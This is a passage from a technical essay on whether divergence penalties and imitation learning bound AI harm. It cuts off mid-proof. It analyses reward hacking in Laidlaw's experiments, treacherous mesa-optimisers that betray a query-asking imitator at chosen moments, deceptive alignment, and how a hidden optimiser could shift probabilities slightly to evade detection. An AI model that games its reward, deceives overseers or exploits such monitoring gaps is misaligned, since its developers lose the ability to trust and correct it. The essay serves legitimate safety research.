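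Even the protection given by a cap on the ratio depends on the reference's true expected loss, which may not be apparent from its record. If a demonstrator has a one-in-a-billion chance per run of causing a loss of a trillion, that chance adds 1,000 to the expected loss, and a quantiliser with q = 0.001 could raise this to a million.

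## Small deviations repeated over many steps

The argument's third premise is that divergence stays small over the whole run as well as at each step. A random walk shows how large the total divergence can become even when the divergence at each step is small.

Suppose a walker takes one pace left or right at each step. The reference policy steps right 50% of the time, and another policy steps right 51% of the time. The divergence of the second policy from the reference is 0.51 ln(0.51/0.5) + 0.49 ln(0.49/0.5), or 0.0002 nats per step. By the chain rule, this adds up to 20 nats over 100,000 steps. By then the biased walker is on average 2,000 paces to the right of its starting point. Under the reference, the walker's final position averages zero with a standard deviation of √100,000, or about 316 paces, so 2,000 paces is more than six standard deviations from the average. About half of the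 biased walker's runs end at least that far to the right, compared with fewer than one in seven billion under the reference.

The bias is hard to notice while the steps are being taken, because an inspector needs 15,000 of them to collect 3 nats of evidence, enough to move even odds that the bias exists to twenty to one.

More generally, a walker that steps right with probability ½ + b has a divergence D of about 2b²n nats after n steps. Its average displacement is 2b√n standard deviations, which equals √(2D). This is also the upper limit for sub-Gaussian quantities, so no policy can move the average further with the same divergence. To keep the lifetime divergence at 0.1 nats over 100,000 steps, the walker could diverge by only a millionth of a nat per step. It would step right 50.07% of the time, and its average final position would be less than half a standard deviation from the reference.

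An average per step also doesn't show how a policy distributes its deviations. A policy could match the reference for 99,999 steps and diverge by all 20 nats on the remaining one. On that step, it could always take an action that the reference takes one time in 485 million.

### Occupancy measures

Many outcomes of interest are conditions that last, such as a patient's blood sugar staying too high. An occupancy measure describes them by the share of time that a policy spends in each state, or in each state and action:

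μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[ Σ γᵗ 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a} ],

where t counts the steps from zero, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. One way to read the formula is to imagine that the run ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. The occupancy measure is then the distribution of the last state and action. With γ = 0.99, runs last 100 steps on average.

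Let A be the per-step divergence between the action probabilities of π and ρ, averaged over the states where π spends its time, and let O be the KL divergence between their occupancy measures. If both policies choose actions based only on the current state, then

A ≤ O ≤ A / (1 − γ).

For the left side, the chain rule shows that O equals A plus the divergence between the shares of time spent in each state. That divergence can't be negative, so O is at least A.

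For the right side, consider the complete record of a run that may end after any step. The run reaches step t with probability γᵗ, so the divergence of the whole record is the sum of the per-step divergences, each multiplied by γᵗ. This sum is the lifetime divergence, A/(1 − γ). The occupancy measure keeps only the last entry of the record, and by the data-processing inequality, discarding the rest can't increase the divergence, so O is at most A/(1 − γ). By the same proof, O lies between A and N × A for runs of a fixed length N in which every step counts equally.

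For a language model, O reaches the upper end. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this for any deterministic environment in which only one sequence of actions leads to each state. Text generation meets this condition because each state contains every token so far, so the last state preserves the full record. They add that few other environments meet it.

For the walker, O depends on what the state includes. With γ = 0.99999, A is 0.0002 nats and A/(1 − γ) is 20 nats. If the state is only the walker's position, O is about 6.4 nats. If it also includes the number of steps taken, O is the full 20 nats, because position and step count together contain all the evidence about the bias.

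### Lasting states and single moments

The dam example shows how far the figures, all in nats, can differ. Suppose a flood lasts until the end of the run, and each step is described by the style of the reply and whether the valley is under water.

| Operator | Average per step | Occupancy divergence | Lifetime divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylist | 0.69 | 0.69 | 693 |
| Saboteur | 0.0069 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
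| Gambler | 0.000014 | 0.007 | 0.014 |

Occupancy divergence reverses the ranking of the stylist and the saboteur. The stylist's replies don't change the state, so a thousand of them count no more than one. The saboteur's valley is under water for half the run on average, compared with 0.05% under the reference policy. The measure therefore gives more weight to actions with lasting effects, which seems closer to what people mean by influence.

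However, an occupancy measure averages over all steps, so a single decisive step can have little effect on it. Suppose an operator copies the reference until the last step and then always opens the gate. The valley floods in every run, and the lifetime divergence is 13.8 nats. But the extra flooding lasts only one step in 1,000, so the occupancy divergence is about 0.0006 nats. Adding the step number and the gate command to the description raises it to 0.014 nats, still a thousandth of the lifetime figure. A limit on occupancy divergence therefore gives almost no protection against an irreversible act near the end of a run.

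### Correlated proxies

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues use occupancy measures to study reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the reward it was given but badly on what its designers wanted. They call a reward an *r-correlated proxy* if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy until the true reward falls below the base policy's.

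In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive the way humans do. But a car optimised for average speed stops on the slip road, and the cars behind it wait indefinitely. Average speed rises because the motorway traffic no longer has to let anyone in.

Their theorem measures both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy:

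gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [ gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) χ²) ],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. To prove it, subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has a variance of 1 − r² under the base policy, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the new policy can raise its average by at most √((1 − r²) χ²). Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward.

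For example, if r is 0.8 and χ² is 0.25, errors in the proxy can account for a gain of at most 0.3 standard deviations. If the proxy reward rises by 0.4, the true reward rises by at least 0.125.

The theorem doesn't ensure that any policy has a positive guaranteed gain. For every r below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy improves both rewards but the guaranteed gain never exceeds zero. Checking the guarantee also requires estimating r, which takes some measurements of the true reward.

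They compared penalties in five settings:

- *Traffic:* automated cars merge onto a motorway among human drivers.
- *Pandemic:* a policy sets the level of lockdown, with a proxy that leaves out the political cost.
- *Glucose:* a policy gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, with a proxy that puts the cost of insulin first.
- *Language model:* a model with 1.4 billion parameters trains on a reward model with 70 million, and a reward model with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.
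- *Gridworld:* a robot waters tomatoes, but its proxy also rewards standing in a sprinkler, from where every tomato looks watered.

The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, using each method's best penalty weight. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. The occupancy measures cover both states and actions.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
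|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as actions | Same as actions |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse seen without one. Penalties on actions improved on the base policy only barely in the pandemic setting and not at all for glucose. Penalties on occupancy did better in both, and for glucose they came close to the −43.4 achieved by a policy trained on the true reward.

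In traffic, the advantage was small and depended on the choice of occupancy measure. A chi-squared penalty on states alone scored −2.18, well below either action penalty. A developer who lacks the true reward also can't use it to pick the best weight.

### Close actions and distant glucose levels

In the glucose setting, Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy whose typical doses are close to the base policy's but which is more likely to give slightly less insulin. Its patients' typical glucose levels are far outside the healthy range, because small shortfalls in insulin add up in their blood sugar much as the walker's bias adds up in its position.

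The outcomes diverge much more than the actions do on an average step. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which bounds the divergence in outcomes by the *total* divergence in actions. These experiments used γ = 0.99, so the total can be 100 times the average. For instance, an average of 0.02 nats per step allows a lifetime divergence of 2 nats, enough to raise an event's frequency from 0.1% to 39% of runs.

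Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a penalty on average action divergence can't guarantee an improvement in true reward. Their counterexample has a good state with a one-way exit to a bad state, which has a higher proxy reward. The base policy leaves the good state with probability 1 − γ per step, and a second policy leaves with twice that probability. As γ approaches 1, both probabilities and the average divergence shrink towards zero. But the second policy still spends about two thirds of its time in the bad state, compared with half for the base policy.

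In this example, the discounted total divergence for a run that starts in the good state stays near 0.13 nats however close γ is to 1. The theorem applies to a divergence penalty fixed before the environment is chosen, so it doesn't rule out a penalty that grows with the length of the run. When rewards are bounded, limiting the lifetime divergence also gives a guarantee, because it limits the occupancy divergence.

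A lifetime limit may still be a poor way to improve a policy. In the glucose experiments, replacing the average with a discounted total would multiply the penalty by 100, but the search over penalty weights already covered a much wider range. With a KL penalty on actions, a weight of 0.0015 gave a true reward of −460, a weight of 0.3 gave −73.4, and no weight beat the base policy's −72.6. This is probably because the penalty applies to every change in dosing, including changes that have little effect on the patient.

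### Compounding errors in imitation

Small errors accumulate in imitation learning. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell studied an imitator that picks the wrong action with probability ε per step in situations the demonstrator encounters. Its error over an episode of T steps can be as large as T²ε, as Cohen and colleagues recount in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*.

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from how long the consequences can last. Suppose a car makes 1,000 steering decisions on a journey, each wrong with probability one in 100,000, and any mistake leaves it in a ditch for the rest of the journey. About 1% of journeys go wrong, and the car spends an average of five steps per journey in the ditch, which is within the formula's limit of ten. The formula is another form of the earlier bound on expected utility, with Tε limiting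 the total variation distance and T as the range of possible losses.

Foster, Block and Misra note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that the quadratic bound is tight even in an environment with three states. If mistakes are recoverable, so that a wrong action reduces total reward by at most μ compared with letting the demonstrator act, the bound falls to about μTε. DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, achieves this lower bound by having the demonstrator label situations that the imitator reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.

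Foster and colleagues showed that imitators can often do well without this extra help. They analysed training that maximises the probability of the demonstrator's recorded actions over whole runs. If the demonstrator never acts at random, the expected loss after n demonstrations is at most about

R ln|Π| / n,

where R is the most that a run can gain or lose and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The number of steps doesn't appear. Roughly, if a candidate would deviate somewhere in 1% of runs, about 100 demonstrations are enough to expose it, whether a run has ten steps or 10,000. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs didn't increase the imitator's loss once the researchers had put rewards on a common scale.

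The result holds only if the candidate policies include the demonstrator's own and a single policy covers all steps. Learning a separate rule for each step brings back the factor of T. Demonstrators who sometimes act at random, as people do, are also harder to imitate. With such demonstrators, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy can grow with T² if a run can gain or lose up to T.

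### Learning to a small lifetime divergence

Training on a demonstrator's records tends to limit KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator), but the bounds on harm require KL(imitator ‖ demonstrator) to be small. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) studies how much data it takes to make this second divergence small over whole runs. Distillation trains a student policy to reproduce a teacher's behaviour.

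In their main setting, the teacher reveals its probability for every action in each situation that comes up. With n complete runs, their method finds a student whose lifetime divergence from the teacher is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

B × [ L* + ln(|Π|/δ) / n ],

where L* is the smallest lifetime divergence that any candidate student achieves. B reflects how unevenly the divergence is spread across runs. More exactly, take the sum of the per-step divergences in each run. For every candidate, the mean square of this sum must be at most B times its mean.

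The number of steps does not appear in the formula, but Liu and colleagues warn that B may grow with the length of a run. If each step has a divergence of at most 1 nat, a run of 1,000 steps may need B = 1,000. With a million candidates and a 1% chance of failure, reducing the second term to 0.1 nats would then take about 184,000 complete runs, ignoring the constant.

The first term is more worrying, because more data doesn't reduce it. If no candidate reproduces the teacher exactly and the best is 0.01 nats away, the student is still only guaranteed to be within about ten nats. Liu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that learns at the best possible rate can avoid a factor of order B in this term. So even when a student with a tiny lifetime divergence exists, there may be no guarantee of finding one nearly as good.

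Liu and colleagues also found that common training objectives can fail for a reason specific to per-step losses. These objectives compare candidate students in situations that earlier students reached. In a two-step example, a bad student often reaches a situation where the good student would differ greatly from the teacher. The good student would almost never reach that situation itself, but it still looks worse in the comparison. With probability at least a quarter, training keeps the bad student throughout a long training period, even though the good student's lifetime divergence is close to zero. Liu and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to situations that a candidate would rarely reach and by capping the loss from any one run.

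If the teacher reveals only the probability of the action that the student chose, the student may need many times more data, because it may never try the actions that the teacher prefers. Learning from the teacher's own runs avoids this need for extra data, but it requires a stronger assumption, that the probability of any run under any candidate is at most a fixed multiple of its probability under the teacher. This assumption excludes any candidate that might do something the teacher never would, so a developer has to rule out such candidates before training begins.

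These results are theoretical, and the method for learning from a student's own runs scores every candidate separately, which would be impractical for a large neural network. The results also assume a supply of complete runs that each start afresh. Cohen and colleagues point out that this isn't possible for a driving system that has only one car and crashes it, or for a salesperson who can't restart a relationship with a client.

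## Bounding a hidden optimiser by a demonstrator's behaviour

The argument's fourth premise is that a bound on divergence still holds if the policy contains an optimiser with its own objective. In one sense this is automatic, because the inequalities apply to every policy, whatever goes on inside it. Establishing the bound is harder, because a mesa-optimiser may act exactly like the demonstrator while anyone is checking. A record of good behaviour therefore doesn't show that the next action will be good.

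In early 2021, the forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* presented the imitation learner from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* as a way round this difficulty. Inner alignment means that a trained model's own objective matches the one its developers trained it on. The post claimed that the learner's construction bounds what mesa-optimisers could accomplish.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

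Cohen and colleagues' imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator. Each model is a policy with a prior weight, the probability the imitator gives it before seeing any data. The list may be infinite. For example, it could contain every program that computes a policy reasonably fast, with the weight halving for each extra bit of program length.

Some programs on such a list could contain optimisers. Call a model treacherous if it predicts the demonstrator correctly until a well-chosen moment, then predicts an action that serves some other objective. An imitator that always followed its most probable model might carry out that action. Cohen and colleagues' imitator instead goes through four steps each time it has to act:

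1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps a top set. A model belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number chosen by the designer.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to that action, and takes the action with that probability.
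4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

Suppose the top set at the dam contains an accurate model of the reference operator and a treacherous one. They agree for 499 steps, so the imitator acts alone. At step 500, the treacherous model predicts with certainty that the operator will open the gate, while the accurate model gives that a one-in-a-million probability. The lowest probability from either model is one in a million for opening the gate and zero for leaving it shut, so the imitator almost always asks the operator. The operator almost certainly leaves the gate shut, which reduces the treacherous model's weight to zero.

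As long as the true model stays in the top set, the imitator's probability of taking any given action by itself is never higher than the demonstrator's. Queries can increase the action's total probability, because the demonstrator may choose it when asked. If θ is the probability of a query, the total is at most (1 + θ) times the action's probability under the demonstrator. All the guarantees about events depend on this factor, which doesn't depend on the treacherous models' objectives.

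Cohen and colleagues tried the method on a simulated travel agency with three clients. An employee tells a restaurant team whether a client's next restaurant should have plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and a photogenic setting. For each of the 12 pairs of client and feature, she says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of her. A client leaves if some other set of preferences explains the recommendations 100 times better than the client's own.

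In 20 simulations with α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked the employee an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client ever left. Clients want a restaurant in three steps out of eight, so the employee handled only about 4% of their requests.

The imitator was very cautious. At step 1,000 of one run, the most probable model assigned a probability of 0.22 to a certain combination of features for the second client, and a rival model assigned it 0.11. The rival was about four million times less probable by then, but it was still in the top set, so the imitator used 0.11.

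### Four theorems

Write w for the prior weight of the true model and |A| for the number of possible actions, and let

s = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

The theorem on *querying* limits the sum of the cubed query probabilities over an endless run:

E [ Σ θₜ³ ] ≤ s.

The imitator may keep querying the demonstrator forever, but its queries must become rarer. The bound uses cubes because disagreement between the imitator's models shrinks only when the demonstrator acts. This happens with probability θ, and the extra factor of θ turns a bound on the sum of θ² into a bound on the sum of θ³.

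The theorem on *the top set* states that the true model stays in it forever with probability at least

1 − α/w.

This holds because 1 divided by the true model's current weight starts at 1/w and on average never rises. The probability that it ever reaches 1/α is therefore at most α/w.

If the true model does stay in the top set, the *divergence* over t steps satisfies

KL(imitator ‖ demonstrator) ≤ s^(1/3) t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w).

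Each step contributes at most θ nats, because no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as probable. For a given limit on the sum of their cubes, the θs have the largest sum when they are all equal. The limit on the total divergence therefore grows as the number of steps to the power of 2/3, and the average divergence per step falls towards zero. This limit applies to the direction of KL divergence that matters for safety.

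The last theorem covers *unlikely events*. Let p be the probability that an event happens within t steps if the demonstrator acts the whole time. Let P be the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true model stays in the top set. The proof shows that

ln(P/p) ≤ (t² s / P)^(1/3),

and the published theorem solves this for P. As p goes to zero, P must go to zero as well, though very slowly.

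Unlike earlier results on imitation, this theorem doesn't require an upper limit on losses. Cohen and colleagues argue that people keep devastating events very improbable, so a rise in the probability of such an event from one in a billion to 1% should cause much more concern than a rise from 1% to 2%. A theory that assumes bounded losses can fail to reflect this difference.

### The guarantee in numbers

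With two actions, a prior weight of 0.01 for the true model, α = 0.001 and a run of 1,000 steps, s is about 4.8 × 10¹² and t²s is about 4.8 × 10¹⁸. This prior weight is generous, since it gives the imitator a one-in-100 chance of guessing the demonstrator's exact policy before it has seen anything.

If the imitator makes the event certain, P = 1 and the right side of the inequality is the cube root of 4.8 × 10¹⁸, or about 1.69 million. The theorem excludes this case only if p is below e^(−1.69 million), a decimal with more than 730,000 zeros after the point. It guarantees that P is below 1% only if p is below about e^(−7.8 million).

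Nothing the reference operator could do at the dam is that improbable. Even opening the gate at all 1,000 steps has probability 10⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about e^(−13,800). For a run of this length, the theorem therefore limits only events that the demonstrator has zero probability of causing.

A cruder argument gives a better limit here. The query probability can't exceed 1, so no action becomes more than twice as probable at any step, and no event becomes more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable over the run. This limits P only when p is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about e^(−693). The theorem improves on this limit only in runs longer than about 14 trillion steps. Even the crude limit gives no protection against an event that the demonstrator causes one time in a billion.

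The theorem on divergence is similarly loose. It allows about 2.1 million nats over the 1,000 steps, whereas the crude argument gives about 693.

The true model also has a chance of up to α/w, or 10%, of dropping out of the top set at some point, after which none of these limits apply. Reducing α to 0.00001 lowers this upper bound to 0.1%, but raises the 1.69 million in the exponent to 169 million.

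The imitator may do much better than the theorems guarantee. If the 531,441 models of the travel agent start with equal weights, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, yet the imitator needed only 487 queries. But even with better constants, the method of proof would still bound the lifetime divergence by roughly the expected number of queries, which is 487 nats for the travel agency. The actual divergence is probably much smaller, because the demonstrator makes the decision whenever the imitator asks. To guarantee 0.1 nats this way, though, an imitator could query the demonstrator only about once in ten runs. When asked in the forum discussion how much data would bring the divergence down to a chosen level, Cohen replied that his bound would never approach zero.

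The work is still valuable as a qualitative result. Cohen and colleagues proved that an imitator can approach a demonstrator's behaviour with increasingly rare queries, even without restarts. They also proved that if the demonstrator would never cause an event, the imitator can't cause it either while the true model is in the top set. This holds for any mesa-optimiser with any objective. They think much tighter bounds are possible, but a developer can't use the existing ones to determine how safe a particular system is.

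### The three assumptions

The proofs assume that the true demonstrator is one of the models. This is possible in theory, because the imitator can be a larger program than the one it imitates. But Cohen and colleagues admit that a computational model of a real demonstrator will always be somewhat wrong. If every model in the top set makes the same mistake, their predictions match and the imitator acts without querying the demonstrator. They suggest, without proof, that the imitator would still rarely cause a bad event if the best available model rarely causes it.

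This assumption is especially doubtful for neural networks. In the forum discussion, Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", first objected that the work assumed away the whole problem. He withdrew the objection after realising that the Bayesian learner represents the training process, not the trained model, but he still doubted that practical training resembles such a learner. Gradient descent, the standard training method, improves a single network in small steps and doesn't keep a ranked list of alternatives.

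Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, suggested training many networks from different random starting points and asking for help when they disagree. Hubinger replied that networks trained by the same process tend to behave alike, so they may all be wrong together. Cohen accepted a similar criticism from another reader and said he claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

The designer must also choose α, which should be a few orders of magnitude below w, but nobody knows w. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* imagined ten billion models with equal weights and α = 0.0001. The top set then has room for only 10,000 models, so the true model is almost certainly missing. Suppose all the others contain optimisers with different goals, each of which would benefit from the demonstrator's death. They could all predict the same fatal action at the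 same moment, and the imitator would take it without asking the demonstrator.

The dead demonstrator responds to every later query by doing nothing, so the remaining models are those that predicted this. The imitation then counts as accurate by the algorithm's standard. Cohen replied that a small enough α can make the probability that the true model ever leaves the top set as low as desired. In this example, however, an α of 10⁻¹¹ would raise s to about 5 × 10⁴⁴. Letting the imitator watch the demonstrator for a while before acting can help, because this usually increases the true model's weight.

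Finally, *the world must respond to an action in the same way whether the demonstrator or the imitator chose it*, and the demonstrator must behave in the same way however often the imitator has asked for help. The first condition fails when the dam company dismisses its supervisor because the AI has arrived, and the second fails when an operator grows careless because the imitator seldom asks. The theorems also cover only the imitator's chosen actions. A commenter pointed out that a treacherous model might affect the world through physical side effects of the computation, such as interference with the hardware.

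### The cost of asking

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano focused on the number of queries. Suppose an imitator considers N models of equal weight, only one of them correct, and faces N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. At one unknown decision, all the wrong models recommend the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, a single wrong model causes a false alarm about the correct action. The imitator can't distinguish the real danger from the false alarms, so it has to query the demonstrator at all N decisions. Since the correct model's weight w is 1/N, the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/w.

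The bound on queries could be enormous. Christiano thought that the prior weight w of a correct model of a person was probably below 2 to the power −10¹⁴. Bayesian predictors usually make a number of errors proportional to the logarithm of 1/w, which would be manageable, but his example shows that this error rate isn't possible here. Cohen agreed and added that his own bound was worse. If α shrinks in proportion to w, his bound on queries grows with the fourth power of 1/w.

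However, Cohen considered the example unrealistic for most of the learning process. If the imitator's first observation were a paragraph of text, at least half of the weight would probably be on models that predicted something else. Each such observation eliminates a large share of the wrong models, so the number of queries grows only logarithmically at first. Eventually only models that can predict correctly remain, and from then on the number of queries depends on the ratio of the weight of treacherous models to the weight of correct ones.

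Kosoy sketched an algorithm whose efficiency depends on this ratio. She assumed two possible actions and deterministic models. The correct model has a prior weight of at least δ, and all the treacherous models together have a weight of at most ε. The learner starts by discarding every model with a weight below δ. At each step, it totals the weight of the remaining models predicting each action. If one action leads by more than ε, or if all the remaining models agree, it takes that action. Otherwise it asks the demonstrator and discards every model that was wrong.

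Treacherous models can't create a lead of more than ε, so the benign models alone would have chosen the same action. Early on, a query happens only when the two sides have nearly equal weight, so each answer eliminates about half of the total. After roughly log(1/ε) queries, the remaining weight is close to ε. Since every model weighs at least δ, at most about ε/δ models are left, and each further query removes at least one. The total number of queries is therefore of the order of

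log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

For example, if δ is one in a million and ε is one in 1,000, the learner needs about 1,000 queries, whereas 1/δ is a million.

Christiano agreed that this settled the number of queries for a Bayesian learner and a demonstrator who never acts at random. He expected a demonstrator who does to require something like ε²/δ² queries, because treachery could then consist of small shifts in probability. He also thought that ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make the algorithm useless. Another comment in the thread questioned the assumption that benign models are enough for safety, since a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if a different harmless model recommended each action.

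Much of the debate was therefore about whether treacherous models are simpler than correct ones and so have more weight. Cohen thought they are probably more complex, because a treacherous model has to predict what the demonstrator would do and also compute when to deviate. Removing the second part should leave a shorter program that is correct.

Christiano replied that part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole. Suppose a short program contains an intelligent agent that works out a detailed simulation of a person and uses it to make predictions. The simulation is part of the program, but writing it out directly could take many more bits than the program itself. If an honest model of a trillion bits is 100 bits longer than the shortest treacherous one, there may be around 2¹⁰⁰ treacherous models simpler than the honest one, because adding meaningless bits to the shortest one produces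 others.

Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about timing. The imitator needs only one query to expose many models that betray it at the same moment, so treacherous models would use up more queries by betraying it at different times. Cohen argued that each optimiser would prefer the moments most valuable to itself and would gain nothing from sacrificing itself to exhaust the demonstrator's patience. Christiano answered that if a billion competent treacherous models face an imitator willing to ask only a billion times, at least one of the best opportunities will go unguarded. Neither persuaded the other, and the theorem doesn't settle the disagreement because it takes w as given.

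### Steering within the demonstrator's normal range

Even with far better constants, the last theorem would do little to limit outcomes that the demonstrator often causes. It ensures that events unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely, but it doesn't prevent a hidden optimiser from making ordinary misconduct much more common.

The earlier random walk shows how an optimiser could use this freedom. Suppose the demonstrator is the unbiased walker, and the top set contains the true model and one rival, which begin with equal weight. The rival predicts a step to the right with probability 51%. The lowest probability that either model assigns is 50% for right and 49% for left, so the imitator asks the demonstrator in the remaining 1% of steps. The demonstrator answers "right" half the time, which brings the total probability of a step to the right to 50.5%.

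After 100,000 steps, the imitator is on average 1,000 paces to the right, more than three standard deviations from the demonstrator's average. It has made about 1,000 queries by then, but each answer provides only 0.0002 nats of evidence against the rival, or 0.2 nats in total. With α = 0.001, removing the rival from the top set takes about 6.9 nats, which requires roughly 35,000 queries. The imitator makes that many queries in about 3.5 million steps, by which time it is about 35,000 paces to the right of where it started.

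The algorithm halved the rival's influence at every step, but it couldn't identify the rival quickly because each of the rival's predictions was nearly correct. Christiano had such small shifts in probability in mind when he guessed that random demonstrators would require more queries. The demonstrator also has too little information, since each question concerns a single step and no single step looks important.

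### The argument from faithful imitation

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue more broadly, without relying on the special algorithm, that an advanced system trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did, so a system that took control and let everyone die would be imitating people extremely poorly. Since training pushes a system towards being indistinguishable from a person, they conclude that anyone who predicts such a catastrophe needs a careful argument for every step.

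They then answer six arguments that imitators are dangerous. The table summarises four of them.

| Argument | How an imitator might become dangerous | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Attention director | A component that decides what to think about seizes resources in order to predict better | Its simplest model of its own actions covers only the computation around it, where it has seen their effects |
| Simplicity of optimality | "Achieve this goal" is simpler than "achieve it as a person would", so the imitator learns the former | Human data clearly differ from perfect planning, and an advanced learner would notice |
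| Character destiny | The imitator takes itself to be continuing a story about an AI that conquers the world | It would write what a human author would write, and no human author knows a plan that works |
| Rational subroutine | Simulating a person's planning requires a planner, which then pursues its own ends | The planner produces a plan inside the simulation, and nothing carries the plan out |

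Another of the six is Christiano's account of where treacherous models might come from. In a simple imaginary universe, intelligent beings evolve and guess that somebody is using their universe as a hypothesis to predict data. They broadcast a copy of the data they expect that person to have, so that the hypothesis gains weight, and later insert false predictions to gain influence. Cohen and Hutter reply that these beings would have to choose which world to copy from among many important and exploitable ones. A hypothesis that samples directly from those worlds, without the beings, makes the same predictions and is simpler. In the 2021 debate, one counter-argument was that a treacherous model may replace the designers' crude prior with a better one, and so find the right predictions sooner.

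The sixth argument is deceptive alignment, in which an optimiser imitates well during training only to survive and pursue its own objective later. Cohen and Hutter point out that this argument originally concerned reinforcement learning. An imitator's internal optimiser would need to believe that it persists from one training update to the next, and nothing it observes requires that belief. They add that its only useful act during training is to approve the output of whichever part does the imitating. A component that always approves could do this equally well, so further training should gradually remove the optimiser. They don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

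These replies make several specific stories less plausible, but the main argument depends on the imitation being good enough. The saboteur is also a poor imitation of the reference operator, but this doesn't show until the gate opens. Ordinary imitation training tends to control the other direction of KL divergence, so a model can do very well at it and still have a small chance of doing something no person would do.

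Grilo (2024) shared a preprint of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Matthew Barnett agreed with its conclusion but found the main argument weak. Barnett argued that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so history provides no evidence about what people would do with that ability. An imitator, on his view, might be safe only because it is weak. Grilo answered that people usually gain power gradually, that most have little desire for it beyond a certain point and that a good imitator would share these traits. Barnett replied that he would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten would want 10 trillion dollars without the broad consent of others, given the chance.

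Barnett's objection applies to any bound based on a demonstrator. The bound depends on how likely the demonstrator would be to cause the event *in the imitator's position*. If the imitator has abilities or opportunities that no person has had, this probability could be much higher than a human record with no such events suggests, even if the imitation is perfect.

Geoffrey Miller objected on the same forum that some people actively want all or a large share of humanity to die, so a system that imitated them could be an extinction risk.

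## When the reference is a learned model of the trusted policy

The argument's fifth premise is that the reference behaves as a trustworthy person would. Nobody can write down a trustworthy person's policy, so developers measure divergence from a model that has learned to predict what people do. Cohen and colleagues argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this substitution can undo the guarantee, however carefully the model learns. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2024 and at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025.

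The setting has three policies: the demonstrator, a learned model of the demonstrator, and an agent that maximises reward while staying close to the learned model. Imitation training limits KL(demonstrator ‖ model), and the penalty on the agent limits KL(agent ‖ model). Safety depends on KL(agent ‖ demonstrator), which neither the training nor the penalty controls.

### Two short distances and an infinite one

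KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so the agent and the demonstrator can both be close to the learned model while the agent is far from the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with biased coins. For example, suppose the demonstrator's coin never lands heads, the learned model's lands heads 1% of the time and the agent's lands heads 2% of the time. The demonstrator's divergence from the model is 0.010 nats and the agent's is 0.004 nats. But the agent's divergence from the demonstrator is infinite, because the agent sometimes does something the demonstrator never does.

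The same can happen at the dam. If the demonstrator is the cautious operator and the learned model is the reference operator, the saboteur is only 6.9 nats from the learned model but infinitely far from the demonstrator.

More data helps only slowly. If a learner starts with a uniform prior over the probability of a flood and observes n runs without one, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) for a flood in the next run. An agent can then make a flood certain while diverging from the learned model by only about ln(n) nats. That is 6.9 nats after 1,000 runs and 13.8 after a million, so each tenfold increase in data adds only 2.3 nats.

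### A switch that past data can't rule out

The paper's main theorem describes a case where more data doesn't increase the required divergence at all. The learner is an idealised one called Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that could be predicting the demonstrator. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, and the learner updates the weights by Bayes' rule. No computer can run this learner exactly, but it imitates the demonstrator very well when KL divergence is measured in one direction. If the program that describes the demonstrator starts with weight w, then KL(demonstrator ‖ model) is at most ln(1/w) over a run of any length.

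Call an event unprecedented if it has never happened before in the run. The event might be the river passing ten metres or the clock reaching a certain date. Write K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies x. The proof then goes as follows:

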